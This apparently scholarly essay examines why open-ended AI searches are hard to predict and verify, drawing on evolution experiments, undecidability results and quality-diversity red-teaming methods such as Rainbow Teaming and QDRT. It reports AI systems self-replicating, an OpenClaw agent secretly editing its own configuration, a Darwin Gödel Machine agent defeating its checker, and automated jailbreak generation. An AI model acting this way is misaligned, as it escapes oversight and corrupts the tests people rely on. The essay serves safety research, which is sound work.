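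The two camps are closer on policy than on theory. Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but is further from them on how urgent the threat is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but argue that it could make an ecosystem possible. For an ecosystem to form, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on, and keep running without people to maintain them.

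### Self-changing agents in everyday use

OpenClaw agents, which people already use, show how software can change after its release. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes five parts of OpenClaw. One receives messages from services such as WhatsApp, another runs the language model, and a scheduler starts tasks at set times. The other two hold the agent's memory and its skills, which both rely on plain text files.

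Those files can influence what the model does next, so an agent that edits them can in effect change its own instructions while the model stays the same. Anything it reads and stores can also affect its later behaviour. Agents on Moltbook read each other's posts, so their behaviour could gradually drift in ways that no owner asked for.

An agent's owner may have requested an odd post on the forum Moltbook, so the post is weak evidence that the agent has drifted. Better evidence would come from giving the agent the same tests before and after its time on the forum, and comparing it with a copy whose files stayed fixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* measured safety in its OpenClaw experiments and did not find the expected decline.

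Neither OpenClaw nor Moltbook was running an open-ended search. None of OpenClaw's five parts produces variants of an agent, compares them and keeps some as parents. An agent that rewrites its instructions changes during its own lifetime, as in the misevolution experiments, and the change may not spread to other agents.

Skills come closer to evolving, because one agent's skill can be copied to another. OpenClaw's users have created more than 5,700 add-on features. As long as people choose which ones to install, this selection is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense. If agents began to alter skills and pass them on without human approval, the skills most likely to be copied would spread, whether or not they were useful to the agents' owners.

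## Why the outputs are hard to predict

People can steer a search more easily if they can predict what it will produce. Open-ended search limits this by definition, because if an observer could foresee a system's later results, the system would not be open-ended for that observer. How much this matters for safety depends on what people need to predict and how far ahead.

### Near and distant forecasts

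Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness using a loss ℓ(t, T), an observer's average error in predicting artifact T from the first t artifacts. A system is open-ended if there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict (novelty), and if seeing more artifacts makes any given later one easier to predict (learnability).

A simple loss that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, the number of steps between the last artifact seen and the one predicted.

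| Artifacts seen | Loss for artifact 20 | Loss for artifact 50 | Loss for the next artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 35 | 1 |
| 19 | 1 | 31 | 1 |

The system shows novelty because artifact 50 is always harder to predict than artifact 20, and learnability because both get easier to predict as the observer sees more. But the loss for the next artifact stays at 1 however long the system runs, so a system can be open-ended and remain as predictable one step ahead as it was at the start. POET's obstacle courses are a rough example. Hughes and colleagues call them learnable because each mutation is small, which makes a course's ancestors useful for predicting it. Someone who updates a forecast every round is much better placed to predict the outputs than someone who forecasts only once, before the search begins.

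A noisy television shows why the definition needs both conditions. Random static is learnable but soon stops being novel, so without the novelty condition it could count as open-ended. If a remote control keeps switching the television to a random, unrelated channel, each switch may bring something new, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. This sequence isn't learnable, but it could count as open-ended if novelty were the only condition.

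The definition doesn't require any particular level of unpredictability. The loss ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 1/(T − t + 1) also meets both conditions. It is 0.50 for the next artifact, 0.67 for the one after and 0.75 for the third, and it keeps rising but never reaches 1. Distant artifacts are therefore hardly any harder to predict than moderately distant ones.

How predictable a search is also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows the perfect strategy for Go and tries to predict how often AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, will beat that strategy. No new version of AlphaZero would surprise the oracle. An average player would be surprised early on, but would eventually find AlphaZero's play too strange to learn from. Better forecasting tools could therefore make the same search more predictable. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness by testing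 how well people predict a system's outputs, which would also show how far ahead their predictions hold.

### From novelty to harm

Sheth and colleagues use this definition to argue that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which limits people's ability to anticipate harm. Their argument has four steps:

1. A lower loss means that the observer gave the artifact a higher probability.
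2. By the novelty condition, there is always a later artifact with a higher expected loss.
3. So there is always a later artifact with a lower expected probability.
4. People are therefore less able to anticipate whether future artifacts will be harmful.

The first step holds for single predictions under log loss, a common measure equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability the observer gave to the actual result. It can fail for averages, which the third step is about. Suppose an observer always gives the actual result a probability of 0.3 for artifact 20. For artifact 50, the observer gives the actual result a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half.

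| Artifact | Probability given to the actual result | Average log loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | always 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.9 or 0.01, equally often | 2.36 | 0.455 |

Artifact 50 has both the higher expected loss and the higher expected probability. This is possible because log loss penalises bad misses heavily. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, while 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11. Sheth and colleagues could easily fix the error by keeping their conclusion in terms of loss. Loss may even be the better measure for safety, since it gives more weight to outcomes the observer had almost ruled out.

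The fourth step has a larger logical gap. An observer may be unable to predict the next artifact and still know that every artifact will stay within some limit. Nobody could have foreseen the courses that the original POET would build, but anyone who had read its settings knew that no gap would be wider than 10 units. The loss in the definition covers only the features that an observer has chosen to predict, so a search can count as novel for the shape of its terrain even when the maximum width of its gaps is known.

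Sheth and colleagues define harm separately from novelty, as a number assigned to each artifact, and define risk as the harm an observer expects. Their novelty condition doesn't connect novelty to harm. When they discuss alignment with human values, they similarly acknowledge that failures can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

The paper's conclusion also requires the assumption that harm depends on features that are hard to predict. This is plausible for one of the paper's examples, a system that makes scientific discoveries, because nobody knows of a simple limit on what a discovery can be used for. Some discoveries might help someone create a dangerous biological agent. The assumption is less plausible for a program that only designs obstacle courses in a simulator.

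Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people a reason to expect high-scoring behaviour. But the reward may give them little idea of how the system will get a high score. Feldt could expect his aircraft brakes to score well eventually, but he didn't expect them to do so by braking so hard that a number in the simulator overflowed.

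A search can also keep producing novelty without ever trying everything. Hughes and colleagues point out that other researchers found strategies that beat reconstructions of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. An endless search may therefore never produce a particular harmful artifact, even a simple one that it could produce.

### Replaying evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues give a different reason why the outputs are hard to predict. The starting conditions of an open-ended search are so far removed from what it eventually produces that a small change early on may have large effects later. One way to test this is to run the same search again and compare the results.

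In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a thought experiment in which the history of life is replayed. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, review the smaller-scale replay experiments that biologists have done since. They note that Gould used "contingency" to mean both that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes and that an outcome can depend on particular earlier events.

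The best-known experiment tests both. In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and began growing them in identical flasks with a limited supply of glucose as food. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use citrate, and its numbers grew several-fold. None of the other 11 had done so by the 2018 review, after more than 65,000 generations.

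A single very rare mutation could explain this, in which case any population might have acquired the ability at any time. Or the ability might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, Blount and other researchers restarted the population from samples taken at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations started from samples of generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that at least one earlier mutation had made it more likely to evolve.

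A test of the bacteria for citrate use at generation 25,000 would have found none, although the ability had already become more likely to evolve. The same could happen in a search for programs or agents. A test for unwanted behaviour shows whether the behaviour is present, but not whether the current programs or agents are a few changes away from it.

A useful change can fail to spread if it appears too early. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to appear. According to Blount and colleagues, Leon's team found that the ability would have slightly helped the original ancestor, but that early in the experiment, mutants much better at using glucose would have outcompeted any bacteria that had it. Further mutations then made citrate use harmful, and later ones made it slightly useful again. By then the competition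 had eased, so bacteria with the ability could survive long enough for more mutations to improve it.

Not everybody agrees that this result shows the importance of history. Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that a different starting strain would probably have evolved citrate use in all 12 flasks. If they are right, the result was rare partly because of Lenski's choice of ancestor. Citrate use would then be less of an accident, but the outcome would still depend on the starting strain, and a forecaster would have to know which differences between strains mattered.

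In another of Lenski's populations, a lineage with lower fitness eventually displaced a fitter one. Replays showed that the less fit lineage won repeatedly because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. A forecaster who compared only current fitness would have predicted the wrong winner. Similarly, two ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored lower than their parents.

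### Nineteen runs of the same program

Software is easier to replay than bacteria because researchers can repeat every condition exactly and change only the seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam (1998) ran Cosmos 19 times with the same ancestors and settings but different seeds. Cosmos is a world similar to Tierra, in which programs have to collect energy as well as copy themselves. Each run lasted 300,000 time steps, with at most 800 programs alive at once.

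They tracked 12 measures, including program length, the time a program took to copy itself, and diversity (the number of different types of program in the population). At ten points in each run, they sampled the measures that showed trends, and they used these samples to compare every pair of runs. They then compared the runs again, using the change in each measure between samples instead of its value. The table shows how many of the other 18 runs each run differed from, on average.

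| Measure | Values, 5% significance level | Values, 0.1% level | Changes, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 13.3 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Program length | 12.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Time between copies | 10.2 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the differences disappear at the stricter level, and Taylor and Hallam warn that comparing so many pairs will produce some false positives. They estimate that a typical run really differed from a third to a half of the others.

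The changes from one sample to the next hardly differed between runs. Taylor and Hallam conclude that the runs behaved in much the same way, but small differences accumulated until the outcomes were far apart. Similarly, if two people start from the same spot and each toss a coin to decide whether to step left or right, they will be about 11 steps apart on average after 100 steps, even though they follow the same rule. But each run had only about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed modest differences in how the runs changed.

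This pattern fits the loss T − t, where each step is easy to predict but the errors add up. It also means that somebody can learn a lot about how a system changes by watching one run closely, but little about where another run will end up.

As a rule of thumb based on their results, Taylor and Hallam recommend nine runs in total to be reasonably sure of seeing more than one kind of outcome. If a repeat run has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, the chance that all eight repeats match it is at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4%.

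Nine runs are too few to reveal rare outcomes reliably. If an outcome occurs in one run out of 12, as citrate use did, nine runs have a 46% chance of missing it. It would take 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Taylor and Hallam expect their results to apply to similar artificial worlds but doubt that we can infer much about biology from them. The programs in Cosmos hardly interacted, because they never evolved the ability to send each other messages. In Tierra and hide-and-seek, by contrast, parasites and players changed the conditions that others had to adapt to, which could make runs diverge more. Ecoffet and colleagues list Taylor and Hallam's study and one by Wagenaar and Adami (2004) as preliminary work on the role of chance in evolutionary algorithms. They point out that neither study covered safety or used the newer kinds of open-ended search.

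### Forking a single run

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effects of shared history from those of later chance. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy its complete state, and continue each copy with a different random seed. Similar results across the copies would suggest that the first part of the run largely determined the outcome, while results that varied widely would suggest that later chance mattered more.

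Engineers could find out when an outcome, such as an unwanted behaviour, became likely by forking a search at several points and counting how many copies from each point produce it. For example, they could fork it 100 times at each of four points.

| Round at which the run was forked | Copies that develop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 100 |
| 2,000 | 40 of 100 |
| 3,000 | 95 of 100 |

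Something between rounds 1,000 and 2,000 made the behaviour much more likely, so the engineers would know which part of the archive to examine. They could also restart the search from round 1,000, but 3% of those runs would still develop the behaviour.

The citrate replays applied this design to bacteria, with frozen samples in place of saved files. A computer can improve on them by copying the entire population exactly, whereas Blount and other researchers restarted each replay from a single type of bacterium.

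Computing time is a practical obstacle. One run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, so ten copies continued from the halfway point would need about 60 more days on the same machines. The method also works only for behaviour that somebody has decided to count, and it doesn't show what happens after the copies stop.

### What no algorithm can decide

Some limits on predicting what programs do are mathematical, and rerunning the programs can't remove them. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute, provided some programs have the property and others lack it.

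No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a forbidden message. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P with its output hidden and then prints the message. The new program prints the message only if P stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

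This rules out a perfect checker for all programs. It doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or a proof that one particular program is harmless. It also doesn't apply to every restricted class of programs. If a search can build programs only from a fixed list of commands, with no way to repeat a command indefinitely, every program will stop, so a checker can run it to see what it does. If none of the commands can delete a file, no program in the class can delete one, so none needs to be checked for that.

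A question can be decidable and still be too hard to answer in practice. A program with only 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different memory states, which is far too many to check one by one. Restricting the class of programs helps most when the restriction itself guarantees the property, as when the programs have no command for deleting files.

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) applies similar reasoning to evolution. It models an evolving organism or population as a program that moves from one state to the next. This evolving system is adapted when a short program can compute a description of the environment from the system's current state, and it has converged once it stays adapted in every later state.

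They show that, for some systems, no algorithm can find the moment of convergence, even with a complete description of the system and its environment. The proof builds a system that runs an arbitrary program in the background and becomes adapted only when that program stops. Predicting when the system will adapt therefore requires predicting when the program will stop, which no algorithm can do for every program.

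Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also prove that a system must be undecidable if it shows what they call strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps growing without large drops. Their measures of complexity give low scores to random strings as well as to very regular ones. If an algorithm could list all the times at which a system was adapted, that algorithm would be a short description of those times. The system's complexity would then keep falling back to a low level, which strong open-ended evolution doesn't allow.

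Their definition is stricter than the ordinary idea of endless change. A program that lists every possible string in order produces more and more complex strings, but it doesn't meet the definition because it keeps returning to simple ones. Unlike the definition by Hughes and colleagues, theirs doesn't depend on an observer, so a search could surprise every human observer without meeting it.

The proofs also assume that a system which never repeats itself has infinitely many possible states. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues leave finite systems to other research. A real computer has finite memory, and people stop their searches after a certain number of rounds. There may be no general method for determining whether a search will ever produce a harmful program, but people can find out what it produces in its first 1,000 rounds by running those rounds in isolation. This isn't a forecast, but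 it can still be done before anyone uses the results. Recognising a harmful program among them is a separate problem.

### What tends to repeat

The broad outcomes of evolution are often repeatable, even when the details vary. All 12 of Lenski's populations evolved faster growth, larger cells and higher fitness. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor after 50,000 generations, while a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Someone could have forecast the fitness of one population quite well from the other 11, but could not have predicted in the same way that one population would evolve the ability to grow on citrate.

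Selection can erase earlier differences between populations. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations and gave them maltose, another sugar, instead of glucose. At first, some grew much better on maltose than others. After 1,000 more generations, their fitness had largely converged.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. They found that replicate populations usually evolve in the same general direction, but differ more in individual traits than in overall fitness, and most in their genes. The title of *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes the same pattern in viruses. The survey also includes starker exceptions, such as a study of algae grown with extra carbon dioxide in which five replicate populations evolved two very different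 responses.

Repetition and dependence on history can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports that separate populations of starving bacteria evolved in strikingly similar ways, but that whether a mutation was useful often depended on which mutations had come before it.

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* gives the example of the rotating motor that drives a microbe's tail, which evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, another major group of single-celled organisms. But lineages with the same problem sometimes solve it differently. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its fingers. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure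 how common convergence is. Striking examples are also easier to notice than cases where it didn't happen, so a long list of them doesn't show how common it is.

Some AI experiments show similar regularities. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same small set of tasks reached similar scores. When hyperagents rewrote their own rule for choosing parents, every run soon arrived at a version of the same standard method. This fits one of the clearer patterns in the biological evidence, that closely related lineages tend to evolve in similar ways. The hyperagents had much in common from the start, because they all used language models that had very likely seen that method in training.

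For safety, it matters which features repeat. Blount and colleagues report that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often perform quite differently in others. By analogy, engineers may be able to predict the benchmark score of a search's best agent while knowing much less about how it will act outside the benchmark.

Lineages also become less likely to evolve the same outcome as they grow apart. Novelty search rewards candidates for being different, so it may reduce the similarity that makes some biological outcomes repeatable. Researchers could test this by forking runs of novelty search and directed search in the same maze and comparing how far the copies diverge under each method.

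## Why the outputs are hard to verify

People can test what an open-ended search has produced even when they couldn't predict it. But they may not be able to fully trust the tests, because the search keeps moving on to new kinds of artifact, tries huge numbers of candidates and builds each one through a long series of changes.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials of a system and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than about once in 1,000 trials. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

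| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A failure rate of 0.1% is high for a system in heavy use, since it means 1,000 failures in a million uses. Estimating the rate from a sample of outputs is also reliable only if future outputs resemble the ones the testers sampled, and novelty search selects for outputs that differ from earlier ones.

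Suppose the testers sampled 3,000 artifacts from the first 1,000 rounds of a search and found none dangerous. In the next 1,000 rounds, 10% of the artifacts are of a kind that didn't exist before, and 5% of those are dangerous. At least 0.5% of the artifacts from the later rounds are then dangerous, five times the limit of 0.1%, even though the testers made no mistake.

Evaluators could test each new kind of behaviour separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Giving 3,000 trials to each of the roughly 13,000 gaits on the six-legged robot's map would take about 39 million trials, almost as many as it took to build the map.

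### False passes in a large search

Evaluators make mistakes, and a large search gives them many chances to make one. If an evaluator wrongly passes one bad candidate in 10,000, a person who checks a few dozen candidates will probably never notice. But in a search of a million candidates, about 100 bad ones will pass. If the search also finds 50 good candidates and the evaluator passes them all, about two-thirds of the accepted candidates will be bad.

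A search can realistically produce a million candidates. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for bin packing, the problem of fitting objects into as few containers as possible.

The figure of 100 assumes that the mistakes are unrelated. In an evolutionary search, a candidate that passes can become a parent, and its offspring may inherit the feature that let it pass. So the real number could be much higher.

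A second test helps if it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests that each pass about one bad candidate in 10,000 would together pass only about one in 100 million. Repeating the same test doesn't catch a candidate that exploits a built-in flaw in it. The program that returned an empty list instead of a sorted one would have passed the same test every time.

### Candidates that were only lucky

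Repeating a test helps when candidates pass by luck. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) studies searches in which a candidate can behave differently from one trial to the next, for example because a robot's sensors are noisy or its starting posture varies. MAP-Elites normally tests each candidate only once, so it tends to store candidates that had an unusually good trial.

*Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a controller that makes a robot walk only 1% of the time. If a search tries 1,000 such controllers once each, about ten will make the robot walk, and some of them may enter the archive as successes.

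Flageat and Cully tested every stored candidate another 512 times to find out how much of an archive was due to luck, then rebuilt the archive using each candidate's median results. Across four simulated robot tasks, MAP-Elites consistently had the largest gap between its recorded scores and the retested ones. In one walking task, its rebuilt archive was worse than one filled with randomly generated controllers.

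MAP-Elites can favour unreliable candidates. A controller whose behaviour varies a lot between trials may land in several different cells, which gives its descendants more places to survive.

One remedy is to test every candidate several times before storing it, but this slows the search. The 2024 experiments allowed 16,384 trials per generation, so testing each new candidate 32 times reduced the number of new candidates from 16,384 to 512.

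Strict testing can also remove stepping stones. In the hardest walking task, searches that repeatedly tested every new candidate tended to get stuck with small archives. A method that tested new candidates once and then retested the whole archive in every generation did much better. Flageat and colleagues suggest that reliable walkers are rare in this task and that a search can reach them only through brittle ones that often fall. If so, it makes sense to let brittle candidates reproduce but require reliability before anyone uses the result.

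Even then, someone has to decide how much performance to trade for reliability. A fast gait may be inherently more likely to end in a fall than a slow one, in which case no gait is both the fastest and the most reliable. Flageat and colleagues let the user specify how much performance to give up for a given gain in consistency.

They also distinguish reproducibility from robustness. A reproducible controller behaves the same way each time under the same conditions, while a robust one also works under new conditions, such as a more slippery floor. The 512 retests measured only reproducibility.

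### Certification over time

Sheth and colleagues express the problem of changing outputs as a formal condition. At time t, an observer who has seen the artifacts so far estimates how much harm an artifact A would do. This estimate is R_t(A), and the observer accepts the artifact as safe if R_t(A) is no higher than a chosen limit, ε. Certification fails over time if there are later times t′ and t*, with t < t′ < t*, such that

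R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

At the early time t, the observer uses the estimate R_t to rate one future artifact as safe and a still later one as too risky. The observer could therefore limit the certificate to the earlier part of the run, or stop the search before the later artifact appears.

The harder case is one in which the observer expects no problem. Let H(A) be the average harm that an artifact would actually cause. The dangerous combination is then

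R_t(A_t*) ≤ ε but H(A_t*) > ε

Suppose the limit is 1 and an observer who has seen ten artifacts judges artifact 50.

| Case | Estimated harm | Actual harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct certificate | 0.4 | 0.3 | the observer accepts a safe artifact |
| Condition as written | 1.6 | 1.5 | the observer can see the problem coming |
| Harder case | 0.7 | 5.0 | the observer accepts a harmful artifact |

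Sheth and colleagues explain their condition by saying that artifacts judged safe early on may not represent the risks of later ones. This explanation fits the harder case better than their formula does.

Novelty can lead an observer to underestimate an artifact's harm, but it can as easily lead them to overestimate it. A cautious observer could raise the estimate for anything unfamiliar. This would catch more harmful artifacts but also reject many harmless ones, even though the purpose of the search is to find unfamiliar artifacts.

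Continuing a search doesn't make the artifacts it has already produced more dangerous. If engineers test a robot controller, freeze it and use it under the same conditions, the test results still apply to it, but not to controllers the search later derives from it.

An agent that edits itself may no longer be the version that people tested. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks.

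### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

When a test reveals harmful behaviour, engineers need to know where it came from so that they can remove it and check related artifacts. According to Sheth and colleagues, this can be difficult because the history behind the behaviour may be impossible to repeat, and it may be unclear which part of that history caused it.

To repeat a run exactly, engineers need the random seed, the starting artifacts and every response from the environment. They can save all of this if the search runs inside a single simulator. If the search relies on a company's language model, they can't repeat the run once the company changes or withdraws the model.

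Sheth and colleagues cite both papers on uncertain quality diversity to support this claim, but those papers study whether a finished candidate repeats its own behaviour, not whether anyone could evolve it again. A controller may walk the same way every time or behave erratically, whether or not anyone could recreate its lineage.

A complete record also doesn't show which change caused a given behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes files without asking, and its lineage contains 20 changes. Engineers could remove one change at a time and test the 20 resulting versions, which would work if a single change were responsible. But if two changes each disabled the request for confirmation, removing either one would leave the behaviour in place, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. Testing every combination would require about a million versions (2²⁰), many of which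 wouldn't run because later changes often depend on earlier ones.

Removing a change from the finished agent can show what the change does in that agent, but not how it affected the search that produced it. Without the change, the search might have chosen other parents and produced different behaviour, or it might have reached the same behaviour through other changes. Sheth and colleagues point out that such knock-on effects make controlled comparisons hard to interpret. Engineers would have to run the search many times with and without the change to separate its effect from chance.

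### Proofs and agents

Some artifacts are easy to check, no matter how long their lineage is or how many attempts failed along the way. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof using only the proof itself. Anyone can likewise check AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying four-by-four matrices by expanding the formulas and confirming that they give the right product. Both checks cover every case the claim applies to, whereas 3,000 trials cover only a sample.

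An agent's behaviour depends on where it runs, what it is asked to do and which tools it has. The same agent may be harmless in a sandbox and dangerous with access to somebody's files.

| Artifact | What a check can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | every step follows | whether the theorem states what people meant |
| Matrix multiplication method | the product is always right | how fast it runs on a particular machine |
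| Walking controller | how it walks in the simulator | how it walks on real ground |
| Coding agent | how it handled the test tasks | what it does with other tasks, tools and users |

The agents that many open-ended searches are meant to produce are therefore the hardest outputs to verify. A search for proofs could produce equally inventive results that are far easier to check.

### From simulation to the real world

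In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from agents that work in simulation but fail in the real world. Running such a search in the real world was then too expensive to be practical, so engineers had to train the agents in a simulator, and the agents could come to rely on the simulator's errors.

The robot that learned to limp dealt with this gap by testing gaits on the real machine and correcting its simulated predictions. This worked partly because a bad gait did little harm. The same approach is harder to justify for an agent that might injure someone during testing.

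Open-ended systems also make real-world tests more laborious. To test each POET walker, somebody would have to build its obstacle course by hand. If a simulated world contains many interacting agents, testers may need many robots.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, in which researchers train agents in a crude simulator and test them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. For POET, they could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics program. If many walkers fell in the second simulator, their success in the first would be shown to be fragile. If they all kept walking, they might still fail outdoors, because both simulators could leave out the same thing, such as wet leaves.

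Another approach, domain randomisation, trains agents in many variations of the simulator, for instance with different amounts of friction, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range. Flageat and colleagues describe this as trying to turn a robustness problem into a reproducibility problem. Domain randomisation can't help with conditions that nobody thought to vary.

### Reading an evolved design

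Engineers depend on testing partly because they cannot work out what an agent will do by reading its design. Ecoffet and colleagues describe several ways to examine a neural network, such as tracing a decision back to particular artificial neurons or finding the inputs that activate them, but these methods often require a lot of manual work and suit only particular types of network.

An ambitious open-ended search might invent its own components and learning rules instead of using a familiar type of network. Ecoffet and colleagues compare understanding the result to reverse-engineering the brain, which neuroscientists have not yet managed. They want methods that can analyse an unfamiliar design automatically, but acknowledge that the problem is hard to define. As a first step, they propose testing how well existing methods work on agents from current open-ended searches.

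An engineer may misunderstand a circuit even with a complete wiring diagram. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on unconnected parts, which an engineer reading its diagram would have had good reason to ignore.

The newer self-modifying agents are easier to read in one respect, because the search changes ordinary program code. Researchers could see in the code how one Darwin Gödel Machine agent had defeated its checker. But that code calls a language model whose inner workings are still hard to interpret. A harmless-looking change to the model's instructions can alter its behaviour in ways that reading the instructions won't reliably reveal.

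### Using open-ended search to find failures

Open-ended search can also help with verification, because a program that is good at finding unexpected behaviour can look for unexpected failures. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Here the attacks are adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to draw an unsafe answer from a model that should refuse.

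The method uses MAP-Elites with a grid of ten kinds of risk, such as self-harm or criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. This gives 100 cells, each with room for one prompt. A language model writes the first prompts, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a different cell to aim for. Cells with weak attacks are more likely to be chosen.
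2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the kind of risk and then for the style.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to its parent.
4. Send the remaining prompts to the target model and record its answers.
5. Have another language model compare each answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt that drew the less safe answer keeps the cell.

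Samvelyan and colleagues compared attacks instead of scoring them, partly to reduce reward hacking. A score also has a maximum, and once an attack reaches it, the program can't detect further improvement.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. On average, attacks were half as successful against models they hadn't been evolved for. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the tested models are several generations old. According to Samvelyan, the method also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

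#### What happened after retraining

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the attacks to make a model safer. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt.

If those prompts were 300 independent trials, one failure would put the failure rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. But when Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the attacks in the final archive worked. The held-out test had used attacks evolved against the old model, while the new search could adapt to the retrained model. Retraining helped, since 39% is far below 92%, but the held-out test made the model look much safer than it was against a new search.

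#### How much depends on the judge

The measured success rate also depends on the evaluator. In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours and gave the target four chances to answer each one. One automatic classifier classified 66 prompts as successful, and another classified 8 as successful. In a cybersecurity experiment, the automatic evaluation rated every attack as successful, while human experts put the rate at 80% to 94%, depending on the model.

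These mistakes matter less in a search for failures than in a search for safe agents. A person can check any answer the judge flags as unsafe, so a false alarm mostly wastes time. But if the judge misses a real failure, the search may discard the prompt that caused it, and nobody will know to check that prompt.

#### Later versions

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes QDRT, which trains models to write attacks instead of evolving individual prompts. Four attacker models specialise in different styles, and a grid sorts attacks by 14 kinds of risk and 11 styles, giving 154 cells. An attacker's reward is the harm score of the target's answer multiplied by the probabilities that the attack matches the requested risk and the requested style, averaged over the target's answers. An answer with a harm score of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 earns 0.36.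 An attacker therefore gains little by repeating one successful trick in every cell.

The developers report that QDRT covered about 28% more of the grid than earlier methods of training attackers and scored about 26% higher on a measure that combines coverage with harmfulness. The targets included the commercial models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat.

In QDRT's tests on three smaller models, Rainbow Teaming covered only 40% to 66% of the cells. One possible reason is that Rainbow Teaming assigns a prompt to the cell it was written for, whereas QDRT uses other models to classify the prompt afterwards. A grid can be full by the first method even if many prompts don't belong in their cells.

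*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search that varies labelled attack strategies instead of the wording of prompts. This search covers a smaller space, but defenders can understand and sort its results more easily.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a preset grid of categories. It groups prompts into species by how compatible their texts are, and a network of links between them determines which can breed. But different wording doesn't always mean a different weakness, which is why Wang and colleagues criticise earlier measures of textual variety.

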